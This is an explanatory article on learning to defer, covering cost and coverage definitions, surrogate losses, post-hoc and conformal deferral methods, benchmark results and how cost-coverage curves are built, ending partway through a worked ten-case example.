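# Learning to defer to human experts: what cost-coverage curves and the area under them measure

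## What is learning to defer, and what do cost and coverage mean in it?

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for sharing decisions between an automated model and a human expert. For each case, the system either gives the model's answer or hands the case to the expert, whose answer is final. The method suits work with too many cases for people to review and some that are too hard for a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection for online merchants, where a model processes most of the thousands of daily purchases and human analysts review the small fraction, perhaps 5%, that are hardest for the model.

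Whoever builds such a system has to choose what share of the cases the model should decide. A cost-coverage curve plots that share on the horizontal axis and the average cost of the final decisions on the vertical axis. The area under the curve summarizes the plot in one number. Researchers use both "cost" and "coverage" in more than one sense, and a reader who assumes the wrong sense will misread the plot.

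### Classifier, rejector and expert

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A classifier predicts from the image whether the patient has pneumonia. A second component, the rejector, uses the same image to decide whether to keep the classifier's prediction or have a radiologist read the X-ray instead. The radiologist may have information that neither component receives, such as the patient's medical history. The correct answer is determined separately, for instance by a consensus of three or more other radiologists, so that both the radiologist's and the classifier's mistakes can be counted.

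Either the classifier or the radiologist decides each case alone. Mozannar and colleagues prefer this to showing the radiologist the classifier's answer as a second opinion, because people tend to rely on such advice even when it is wrong.

Write x for the image, y for the correct diagnosis, m(x) for the classifier's answer and h(z) for the radiologist's, where z is whatever the radiologist knows. The rejector r(x) equals 0 when the machine keeps the case and 1 when it defers. A loss ℓ puts a number on the harm of each answer. The loss of the whole system is then

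L(m, r) = E[ ℓ(m(x), y) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ(h(z), y) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. In words: take the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps, add the human's loss on the cases it defers, and average over all of them. If every wrong answer counts 1 and every right answer 0, L is the error rate of the human and machine together, which Mozannar and colleagues call the system error. *System cost* is the wider term. A missed pneumonia may do much more harm than a false alarm, and ℓ can weigh the two accordingly.

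*Coverage* is the share of cases that the machine decides alone, or the probability that r(x) = 0. At a coverage of 1 the machine decides every case, and at 0 the human does. The *deferral rate* is 1 minus coverage. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage the same way but reverses the switch, so that 1 means the machine keeps the case.

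Suppose the hospital has 1,000 X-rays. The classifier keeps 700 and gets 35 wrong, and the radiologist reads the other 300 and gets 12 wrong. Coverage is 0.7 and the deferral rate is 0.3. If all errors count equally, the system cost is 47 in 1,000, or 4.7%.

This sum leaves out the radiologist's time. The *review fee* is the price of one human reading, whether the reading is right or wrong. If a reading costs a fiftieth as much as a misdiagnosis, 300 readings cost as much as 6 misdiagnoses, and the total rises from 47 to 53. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for such a fee as an extra term in the human's loss, and Mozannar and colleagues allow for optional penalties on both sides. Both papers concentrate on the version without the fee or penalties.

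### The two meanings of cost

"Cost" can therefore mean the harm of wrong decisions or the expense of asking a person, and some papers use it for either. In Mao's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), an "expert" may also be a larger and more expensive model, and an expert's cost can stand for the computing resources it needs or the quality of its performance. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) lets cost stand for prediction quality, latency or other computational aspects. A proof can hold under any of these meanings, but a plot has to specify which one it uses, because a low value could mean few mistakes or little use of people. The evaluation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by defining cost as the average harm of misclassification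 per 100 cases and treating the experts' limited capacity as a separate constraint.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives figures from which we can calculate how much the choice can matter. Its model classifies days on the Columbia River as safe or too warm for salmon, and a deferral policy picks the days that an expert should check. A missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. These costs are illustrative rather than measured. Since each review costs one unit, the average review cost per day equals the share of days reviewed, and the rest of the total cost comes from wrong decisions.

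| Policy | Days reviewed | Total cost per day | Review fees | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer when the model's confidence is low | 31.0% | 0.416 | 0.310 | 0.106 |
| Defer by a learned estimate of error | 44.0% | 0.567 | 0.440 | 0.127 |
| No review, alarm threshold set by error costs | 0% | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| Second hand-made heuristic | 55.1% | 0.814 | 0.551 | 0.263 |
| First hand-made heuristic | 74.8% | 1.244 | 0.748 | 0.496 |

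The fully automatic policy beats both heuristics when the fees are included, but it is the worst of the five when they are left out. The ranking with fees suits an agency that pays for each review. The ranking without fees suits one that already has reviewers on salary and wants to know how many warm days will be missed.

The general relation is simple when the fee is the same for every case:

total cost = system cost + review fee × (1 − coverage)

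The fee adds nothing at coverage 1 and its full amount at coverage 0, so it raises the human end of the curve. A perfect reviewer who checked the river every day would cost 0 on a plot of harm alone. With the fee, that reviewer would cost 1 unit per day, well above the 0.596 of the policy with no review. Two systems at the same coverage keep their order, because the fee adds the same amount to both. But the fee can change the coverage at which a system has the lowest cost, and the order of systems that run at different coverages, as in the table. A cost-coverage curve is easier to read with the fee left out of the vertical axis, because the horizontal axis already shows the human's share of the cases.

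In training, "cost" often also means a setting that the developer chooses. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies models that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive their answer from those. Its "defer cost" is a penalty for deferring, set before training. At very low penalties, the system handed every case to the human. The machine kept about 30% of the cases at a penalty of 0.05 and about 83% at 0.15, while a comparison system kept about 6% and 55%. Equal penalties thus led to very different amounts of human work, so a plot with the penalty on its horizontal axis would not compare the two systems at equal coverage.

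Some developers limit the amount of human work instead of assigning it a cost. Mozannar and colleagues cap the deferral rate because the human's time is limited. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), the user specifies a minimum coverage. The two constraints are equivalent, since deferring at most 30% of cases means covering at least 70%.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

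The idea began with classifiers that could decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" in 1957. His 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gives an optimal rule for rejecting and relates the error probability to the rejection probability. In the simplest version, each rejection carries a fixed penalty c, the classifier answers only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c, and nobody takes over the rejected cases.

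*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied the same option under the name selective classification, and called the trade of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. Risk here is the error rate on the cases the classifier keeps, so what happens to the other cases still does not affect it. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed training a classifier and a rejector together. According to Mao, they argued that a threshold on the classifier's confidence is generally not the best way to reject cases, unless the classifier is already the best possible one. Each rejection in their method still carried a fixed penalty.

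Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named learning to defer in 2018 and included the human's own errors in the objective. Leitão and colleagues explain that the human may be just as inaccurate as the model on some cases that confuse it, so it may be better to defer other cases, on which the model is more confident but the human would still outperform it. The 2018 objective penalizes the human's mistakes on deferred cases and adds a constant penalty for each deferral. Mozannar and Sontag point out that replacing the human's loss ℓ(h(z), y) in the system loss above with a constant c gives the older reject-option problem.

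Training on the new objective was difficult. Mozannar and Sontag tried their own implementation of the 2018 approach on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and it learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the human's loss stayed the same, so the objective always favoured keeping the case. Their alternative treats "defer" as an extra class. They proved that its surrogate loss, a smooth training objective used in place of the error count, has the right minimum if the model can represent any function. Real models cannot, and three years later Mozannar and colleagues constructed a case in which a simple linear classifier and rejector could together make no errors, but the earlier methods they tested failed to find a good pair. Keswani and colleagues had already extended learning to defer to settings with several human experts in 2021,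 as Leitão and colleagues note, and Mao's thesis develops the theory of those settings. More recently, Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human is equally good all day.

### Why one number was not enough

A trained rejector comes with a threshold, at which the system has one accuracy and one coverage. Mozannar and Sontag's results on CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from crowdworkers, show why this makes systems hard to compare. Their best method reached a system accuracy of 96.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. A baseline that compares the machine's confidence with the human's reached 95.1% at 79.5%. The first is more accurate by 1.2 points, but it deferred more than twice as many images (48% against 21%). These figures don't show whether it would still be more accurate if both deferred a fifth of the images. Accuracy alone also hides the baseline's benefit. The simulated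 annotator was right 95.2% of the time without any machine, and the baseline got about the same accuracy with a fifth of the human work.

Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods differently for chest X-rays, because querying a radiologist might be expensive and a clinic might therefore limit how often the system does it. They ordered the test images by a deferral score, which is higher where the method favours deferring to the human, and moved the threshold so that the machine kept from 1% to 100% of the images, in steps of 1%. This gave a curve for each method, and theirs was above both baselines over the whole range. The vertical axis showed AU-ROC, a measure of how well the combined system ranks patients with a condition above those without it, rather than cost. The radiologist was simulated, always right when the X-ray showed support devices and right 70% of the time otherwise, so the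 experiment is weak evidence about real radiologists. But it did compare the methods at equal human workload, measured by the number of deferred images.

### Names for the curve

The curve has no settled name. Zhang and colleagues plot an *accuracy–coverage curve* and abbreviate the area under it to AUACC. When all errors cost the same, this is the cost-coverage curve upside down, because accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so a larger area is better. Yu and colleagues plot cost against the "escalation rate", their term for the deferral rate, which mirrors the curve from left to right. They use *cost–budget frontier* for the lowest cost attainable with a given number of reviews. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the term *accuracy-workload trade-off*, and other papers use *deferral curve* or *joint risk-coverage curve*.

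Some similar terms have different meanings. A *risk-coverage curve* that is not called "joint" usually follows El-Yaniv and Wiener and leaves out the human's answers. *Error coverage*, in Yu and colleagues' paper, is the share of the model's errors that go to a reviewer. The *miscoverage rate* in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* comes from conformal prediction, in which the model returns a set of candidate answers. It is the rate at which that set may leave out the correct answer.

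## How does a system decide which cases to hand to a human?

The ideal rule is to defer a case when the human's expected cost plus the review fee is lower than the machine's expected cost. It follows from the system loss L(m, r) above. That loss is an average over cases, and the decision on one case does not change the cost of any other, so the lowest average comes from taking the cheaper option each time. For an X-ray x, write a(x) for the classifier's expected cost, b(x) for the radiologist's and c for the review fee:

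a(x) = E[ ℓ(m(x), y) | x ]

b(x) = E[ ℓ(h(z), y) | x ]

Keeping the case costs a(x) and deferring it costs b(x) + c. The system should therefore defer when

a(x) − b(x) > c

The left side is the expected gain from deferring. If all errors count equally, the gain on a single X-ray is 1 when only the radiologist is right, −1 when only the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. The rejector has to decide before anyone knows which case applies, so at best it can use the average gain over similar X-rays. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for equal error costs and no fee. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) gave the version with a fixed fee.

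Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues showed in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that the loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the expected gain and the fee, so mistakes do little harm when the two are close. They also showed that a cap on the deferral rate leads to the same rule. Under mild conditions, every cap corresponds to some fee c at which the rule defers exactly that share of cases. A deferral score gives the best curve if it ranks cases by expected gain. Running the system at a given fee also requires the right threshold, which a correct ranking doesn't guarantee.

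A system that can defer only some cases makes the fewest errors by deferring those where the human improves most on the machine, which are not always those where the machine is least confident. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred X-rays, on which the classifier is wrong 40% of the time and the radiologist 50%, and 100 sharp ones, on which the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the radiologist 5%. The radiologist has time to read only 100. The classifier alone would make 60 errors. Deferring the blurred X-rays, where the classifier is least confident, raises the total to 50 + 20 = 70, while deferring the sharp ones lowers it to 40 + 5 = 45.

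Nobody knows a(x) and b(x), so every practical method estimates them, or their difference, or leaves one of them out.

| Method | What it learns | Data it needs | Deferral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The classifier | Cases with correct answers | 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability |
| Separate estimates | The classifier, and a model of the human's errors | The same, plus human answers on some cases | Estimated machine error minus estimated human error |
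| Joint training | Classifier and rejector together | Correct and human answers on the training cases | "Defer" output minus the highest class output |
| Post-hoc rejector | Only the rejector, for a finished classifier | Correct and human answers, preferably on held-out cases | Estimated gain or a related score |
| Conformal deferral | No new model, only a cutoff and a table of each expert's mistakes | A calibration set with correct answers, and some hundreds of answers from each expert | Number of answers the machine cannot rule out |

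### Thresholding the machine's confidence

A confidence threshold uses a(x), the machine's chance of being right, and treats b(x) as a constant. It needs no human answers, which is its main practical advantage. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that it gives the same curve as the ideal rule if ranking the cases by a(x) puts them in the same order as ranking them by the machine's advantage over the second decision-maker.

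The orders agree if the human is equally reliable on every case. They can also agree if the human finds the machine's hard cases harder too, as long as the human's error rises more slowly. For example, if the machine's error rates on three cases are 10%, 20% and 40% and the human's are 5%, 8% and 15%, deferring gains 5, 12 and 25 percentage points, so the least confident case is still the best one to defer. The blurred X-rays don't meet this condition. The result also applies to the machine's true chance of being right, and a model's reported confidence is only an estimate of that.

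Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition fails. Their "expert" was a second neural network, usually a larger one, so the experiments test the logic of deferral but not how humans behave.

In the first, the second network was a specialist, trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection with 119 classes of dog, and on a varying share of the other pictures. When the training data included all the other pictures, deferring based on the first network's confidence alone did about as well as a rule that also used the second network's confidence. With only 4% or 2% of them, it did clearly worse, because it sent pictures of other things to a network trained mostly on dogs.

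In the second, they gave random labels to the training pictures of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image set. Neither network could do better than chance on those classes. The first network had low confidence on them, so the confidence rule used its deferrals on cases where the second network could not help.

In the third setting, the class frequencies changed between training and testing. Both networks were trained on 500 pictures of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of each. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and a rejector trained to predict the difference between the two networks identified more of those cases than confidence did.

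On ordinary, clean data, confidence was hard to beat. It also did better than a learned estimate of error in the Columbia River comparison above.

### Estimating the human's errors separately

The direct way to repair the confidence rule is to estimate b(x) as well. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues proposed training a classifier as usual, training a second model to predict whether the human will be wrong, and deferring when the human's estimated error is lower than the classifier's. The classifier can learn from every labelled case, including those that no human expert has answered. In their CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 images without human answers and about 5,000 with them, and only the second model was limited to the smaller set.

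If both estimates are accurate, this gives the ideal rule. Its weakness is that the classifier is trained without regard to the human. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with an artificial example with two groups of cases. The human is always right about the larger group, which is too complicated for a linear classifier, one that can only draw a straight boundary. In the smaller group, a straight boundary easily separates the classes. A linear classifier trained on both groups fits a compromise between them and may not separate the classes in either. It would be better to train it on the smaller group alone and leave the larger group to the human.

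### Training the classifier and rejector together

Joint training lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep. Gradient-based training can't minimize the error count directly because the count changes in jumps, so developers minimize a smooth surrogate loss instead.

Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss gives the network one output for each class and one more for "defer". The softmax function turns these outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Write p(k) for the share of class k and p(defer) for the extra one. The loss on one case is

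−log p(y) − 1{h = y} · log p(defer)

If the human is wrong, only the first term remains, and the network trains on the correct answer as usual. If the human is right, the loss also falls as the "defer" share grows.

Let q(x) be the chance that the human is right. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the loss is lowest when

p(k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + q(x))

p(defer) = q(x) / (1 + q(x))

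The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer. This is the ideal rule when there is no fee for deferring, and a surrogate that yields the ideal rule is called *consistent*.

The shares give a poor estimate of q(x) itself. Solving the second equation gives q(x) = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)), which exceeds 1 whenever the network puts more than half its total on "defer". Verma and Nalisnick's *one-vs-all* loss of 2022 avoids this by training the network to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and another for whether the human is right. This last prediction is a valid probability, and the loss is also consistent.

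Since real models cannot represent every function, Mozannar and colleagues wanted a different guarantee: if the chosen type of model contains a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, minimizing the loss should find such a pair. They call this *realizable consistency*, and their realizable surrogate has it:

−2 · log( p(y) + 1{h = y} · p(defer) )

The two shares are now added inside one logarithm, so when the human is right, it does not matter which share is large. Suppose the human is right and the network puts 0.90 on "defer" and 0.05 on the correct class. Deferring is a good decision here, but the softmax loss is still 3.10 (with natural logarithms). Nearly all of that comes from the low share on the correct class, even though the human will decide the case. The realizable surrogate loss is 0.10.

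Mozannar and Sontag had already added a weight to the softmax loss that reduces the pressure on the classifier to fit the human's cases. In 200 simulations with linear models and two groups of cases, joint training with the weight set to zero beat separate estimates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The advantage disappeared at the other two weights they tried, so joint training helped in these simulations only when the loss did not push the classifier to fit the human's cases.

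A classifier that leaves some cases to a human can be very inaccurate on them. If the hospital later loses its radiologist and runs the system at a coverage of 1, the classifier has to decide those cases as well. Mozannar and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss to limit these errors, but this loses the realizable guarantee. They then choose the deferral threshold on separate validation data. They did not know whether their surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that their 2024 work settled the question with a broader family of losses that is consistent in both senses.

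### Why no efficient method can be sure to succeed

Mozannar and colleagues also proved that finding a good linear classifier and linear rejector is computationally hard, even when some pair makes no errors. Unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists believe is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair with an error rate below ½ − ε, for any small ε, while random guessing gives an error rate of ½. Without deferral, linear programming can efficiently find a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

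The proof uses a human who always answers 0. The system then answers 1 only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers 1. Each condition selects the cases on one side of a straight boundary, so the system answers 1 in the overlap of two half-spaces. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that learning such an overlap is hard, even if the goal is only to do slightly better than chance. An efficient method for finding good pairs of classifier and rejector would also solve that problem.

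This result concerns the worst case. For moderate amounts of data, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which two yes-or-no variables for each training case record whether the classifier errs and whether the rejector defers. Standard software can solve the program exactly, even with a cap on the deferral rate added as a constraint. On 1,000 simulated cases for which no classifier and rejector pair was perfect, the program reached an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the realizable surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. The lowest possible error was 7.5%.

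The theorem also explains why the realizable surrogate is not convex, which is a drawback. The softmax loss is convex in the network's outputs, so training a linear model with it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A convex loss that was sure to find the perfect linear pair would give an efficient algorithm for a problem that, by the theorem, has none.

### What happens when reviews cost money

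The losses above leave out the review fee. Narasimhan and colleagues found that putting it into the softmax loss can spoil the classifier. In their version, the fee adds a term that pushes up the shares of all classes, including the wrong ones. If the human is sure to be wrong on a case and there are K classes, the best possible shares become

p(k) = ( P(y = k | x) + c ) / (1 + K·c)

Suppose there are 100 classes, the fee is a tenth of the cost of an error, and the correct class is certain. Its share should be 0.10, and each wrong class should get about 0.009. Without the fee, the shares would be 1 and 0. The correct class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but with limited data the network easily confuses classes whose targets are this close. Narasimhan and colleagues confirmed this *underfitting* on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell as the fee rose, even on the training images.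 The one-vs-all loss had the same problem. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula is slightly tighter and underfits only on cases that the human gets wrong.

The remedy is to train the classifier without the fee, c, and add the fee afterwards. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, threshold correction, estimates the class probabilities and the human's error once, then defers when the machine's estimated error is at least the human's plus c, so changing the fee requires no retraining. The second freezes the classifier and trains a rejector on the costs of the machine's and the human's answers, with the fee included in the human's cost.

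In tests with specialist networks as experts, both methods beat the softmax and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates. The difference was largest when few cases went to the expert, which happens when the fee for deferring is high. At high fees, the jointly trained systems were less accurate than an ordinary classifier with no expert. Threshold correction did slightly better on real images but worse on simulated data where a linear model could not estimate the class probabilities well.

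### Adding a rejector to a finished model

Post-hoc methods also suit organizations that have bought a model or cannot afford to retrain one. The simplest version in Jitkrittum and colleagues' paper estimates the gain from deferring directly. It labels each held-out case 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the machine was right and 0 otherwise. A small network then learns to predict that number from the machine's class probabilities, and its prediction is the deferral score.

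Learning which cases to defer requires enough held-out cases, because only those on which exactly one of the model and the expert is right are informative. In one ImageNet test, where the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, the small network overfitted its training cases even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If nothing in the input predicts when the expert will err, a post-hoc rejector that estimates the expert's reliability can learn only the average, so it ranks cases by the model's confidence.

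Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, use a less direct method that compares two reweighted versions of the data. One version gives more weight to cases the machine handles well, and the other to cases the expert handles well, while both stay close to the original data. A case is a good one to defer if it is much more common in the expert's version than in the machine's, which is measured by the ratio between its frequencies in the two versions, called the *density ratio*.

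The method estimates the ratio by training an ordinary two-way classifier. Each held-out case enters the classifier's training data twice, once on the machine's side with weight exp(−machine's loss / γ) and once on the expert's side with weight exp(−expert's loss / γ), where γ controls how strongly losses count. With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for an error, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. If both are right or both are wrong, the weights are equal and the case favours neither side. If only the expert is right, the machine's side has weight 0.14 and the expert's side has weight 1, so training moves the score for similar cases towards deferral. Changing the deferral rate afterwards only requires moving the threshold.

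Soen and colleagues proved that this method is consistent when all errors count equally, but only for a given fee and its matching threshold, and with a different γ for each side if the fee is above zero. The proof does not cover curves made by moving the threshold on a single score. Their experiments used such curves, on CIFAR-100 and on small medical images, with neural networks as experts. The methods did about equally well on clean data, but the density-ratio method usually came first or second when the data had noisy labels or rare classes, or when the experts were specialists.

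The density-ratio method's closest rival was predicting the gain directly, which did better on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on skin images with a specialist, but failed badly on tissue images with a specialist. The density-ratio method was therefore safer in these tests. The losses in the experiments used the expert's class probabilities, which a radiologist who gives a single diagnosis does not supply. A version for such experts would have to use only whether each answer was right or wrong.

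### Deferring without training a rejector

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* starts with a trained classifier and uses conformal prediction to turn its output into a set of plausible answers. The cutoff for including an answer is calibrated on 1,000 labelled cases, so that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it, but if there are several, the system defers to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those answers apart.

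Instead of training, the method uses a record of each expert's past mistakes. It used 1,500 answers per expert on CIFAR-10H and 840 on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, while the trained methods used 50,000 and 8,000. The strongest trained method needed somewhere between 11,000 and 18,000 answers per expert to reliably outperform it on CIFAR-10H.

The accuracy figures need the deferral rates beside them. These are the results with one of the three classifiers tested, ResNet-18:

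| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, conformal | 99.2% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10H, best trained method | 99.6% | 100% |
| HAM10000, conformal | 89.6% | 39% |
| HAM10000, best trained method | 89.2% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10H, the trained method gained 0.4 points by sending every image to a human. On HAM10000, the conformal method gained 0.4 points with more than twice as many deferrals. The methods had different coverage in both comparisons, and the HAM10000 experts were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

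The rule compares experts with each other but never with the machine, so it defers an ambiguous case even if every expert would do worse, as with the blurred X-rays. It also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases of the same class. Changing the coverage requires changing how often the set may miss the correct answer. When this permitted miss rate is high, one common way of building the sets returns empty ones. The system defers those cases too, so beyond some point raising the rate sends more cases to humans instead of fewer.

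### The 2023 benchmark and what has changed since

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of its time. They tested seven methods on simulated data, on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert, and on five datasets with real human answers. Of those five, one is for predicting reoffending (COMPAS), one contains hate speech, one contains chest X-rays, and two contain everyday images. One of the everyday image sets, ImageNet-16H, was tested at four levels of added noise. They ran each method five times on different splits of the data. The table gives system accuracy in percent for five of the methods, at the coverage each method produced.

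| Dataset | Realizable surrogate | Softmax | One-vs-all | Separate estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Simulated, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
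| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| X-ray, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

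With simulated experts, the realizable surrogate beat the other four methods every time, although the 2018 loss of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel did better (99.2%) where a perfect pair existed. With real human answers, plain confidence was best in four of the nine rows and the realizable surrogate in three. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying separate estimates first, but these beat confidence in only three of the nine rows. Most of the differences are small. ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 images, a fifth of which were used for testing, so one image changes the score of a single run by about 0.4 points.

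Simulated experts tend to have sharply bounded skills, such as perfect accuracy on five classes and guessing on the rest. Modelling the expert helps most under these conditions. The later work on confidence and specialists fits this pattern.

Newer losses have brought modest gains in accuracy. Mao and colleagues tested theirs with two simulated experts, each always right on its own 30% of the classes. Their loss beat two earlier ones on all four image datasets, by 0.2 to 0.5 points over the better of the two. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 96.1%, against 95.9% and 95.8%. But the machine classified only 27% of those images itself, compared with 65% and 79% under the earlier losses. A gain of 0.2 points over the better earlier loss may not justify about twice as many deferrals, and accuracy at one operating point is not enough to tell whether it does.

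### Why several experts make training harder

With several experts, the ideal rule barely changes. The system picks the expert most likely to be right and hands over the case if that expert is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. Training gets harder because the usual losses put all classes and all experts into one softmax.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) describes how this affects the softmax loss, which gains one more term for every expert who is right. A case that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much in training as it would in ordinary classification. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and gives too little weight to those where the choice between machine and human is close.

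The softmax targets also shrink as experts are added. If the machine is right with probability 0.95 and each expert with probability 0.90, the targets with one expert are 0.50 for the machine's answer and 0.47 for deferral. With eight experts, they are 0.116 for the machine's answer and 0.110 for deferral to each expert. The right decision is the same, but the network has to learn a much smaller difference.

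In 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed fixing this by rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. Montreuil and colleagues show that this pushes down the scores of all the other experts who were right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score by chance keeps getting the reward, and a specialist who is valuable on a few rare cases can drop out of use. The loss that Montreuil and colleagues propose uses a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, so that one expert's score no longer affects another's. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10H and Covertype, a dataset of forest types, it was the only method that beat the classifier alone on all three.

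## How is a cost-coverage curve built?

A developer builds a cost-coverage curve by deferring the cases of a test set one at a time, in order of their deferral scores, and recording the system cost after each step. The test set must contain the correct answer, the machine's answer and the human's answer for every case. This includes the cases that the machine would normally keep, because every case goes to the human somewhere on the curve. With n test cases, the procedure is:

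1. Compute the deferral score of each case.
2. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For each k from 0 to n, use the human's answer on the first k cases and the machine's answer on the rest, and average the cost of the n answers.
4. Plot each average at coverage 1 − k/n and join the points.

Each step changes the answer on only one case. If g(k) is the gain on the kth case in the order, meaning the machine's cost on it minus the human's, then

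C(k) = C(k − 1) − g(k) / n

where C(0) is the cost of the machine alone. When all errors count equally, every step lowers the curve by 1/n, raises it by 1/n or leaves it level. Unequal costs make some steps much taller. In the Columbia River study, Yu and colleagues tested on 1,208 days, and a missed warm day cost 100 units. Sending one such day to a reviewer who gets it right lowers the average by 0.083 units, before the review fee. Their best policy had a total cost of only 0.416 per day, so the position of a few days in the order can visibly change the curve.

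### Order and ties

The scores affect the curve only by ordering the cases. A model with 99% confidence on one case and 98% on another can have the same curve as a model with 90% and 60%. Jitkrittum and colleagues rely on this in their proof that confidence is sometimes enough. They define the curve as a set of pairs, each containing a deferral rate and the accuracy at that rate, and compare two scores at the same rate. If both scores order the cases identically, a deferral rate of 30% selects the same cases under either score, so the accuracy is the same.

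Two different orders can also give the same curve, because the cost depends only on the total gain from the deferred cases. For example, swapping two adjacent cases with equal gains leaves the curve unchanged.

Tied scores need a separate rule because the procedure defers cases one at a time, but no threshold can separate cases with the same score. Sorting software often leaves ties in the order of the test file. This is harmless if the order is random, but it distorts the curve if the file lists, say, all the easy cases first. A safer method is to compute the cost before and after deferring the whole tied group and draw a straight line between the two points, which gives the average over all possible orders. Ties matter most for scores with few distinct values. For example, if the score is the number of answers that a conformal method cannot rule out, a problem with ten classes allows at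 most eleven values, so at most twelve points on the curve correspond to real thresholds.

### A worked example with ten cases

Suppose the test set has ten cases, A to J, and all errors count equally. The machine is wrong on A, B, C and D, and the human is wrong on C and E.

| Cases | Machine | Human | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | wrong | right | 1 |
| C | wrong | wrong | 0 |
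| E | right | wrong | −1 |
| F, G, H, I, J | right | right | 0 |

A confidence score, which depends only on the machine's uncertainty, ranks the cases for deferral in the order C, A, B, E, D, F, G, H, I, J. An expert-aware score, which also includes an estimate of the human's errors, ranks them in the order A, F, B, D, C, G, H, I, J, E. The table gives the system cost after each deferral, with the newly deferred case in brackets.

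| Deferred | Coverage | Confidence score | Expert-aware score | Random line | Oracle curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 (C) | 0.3 (A) | 0.38 | 0.3 (A) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (A) | 0.3 (F) | 0.36 | 0.2 (B) |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 (B) | 0.2 (B) | 0.34 | 0.1 (D) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 (E) | 0.1 (D) | 0.32 | 0.1 (C) |
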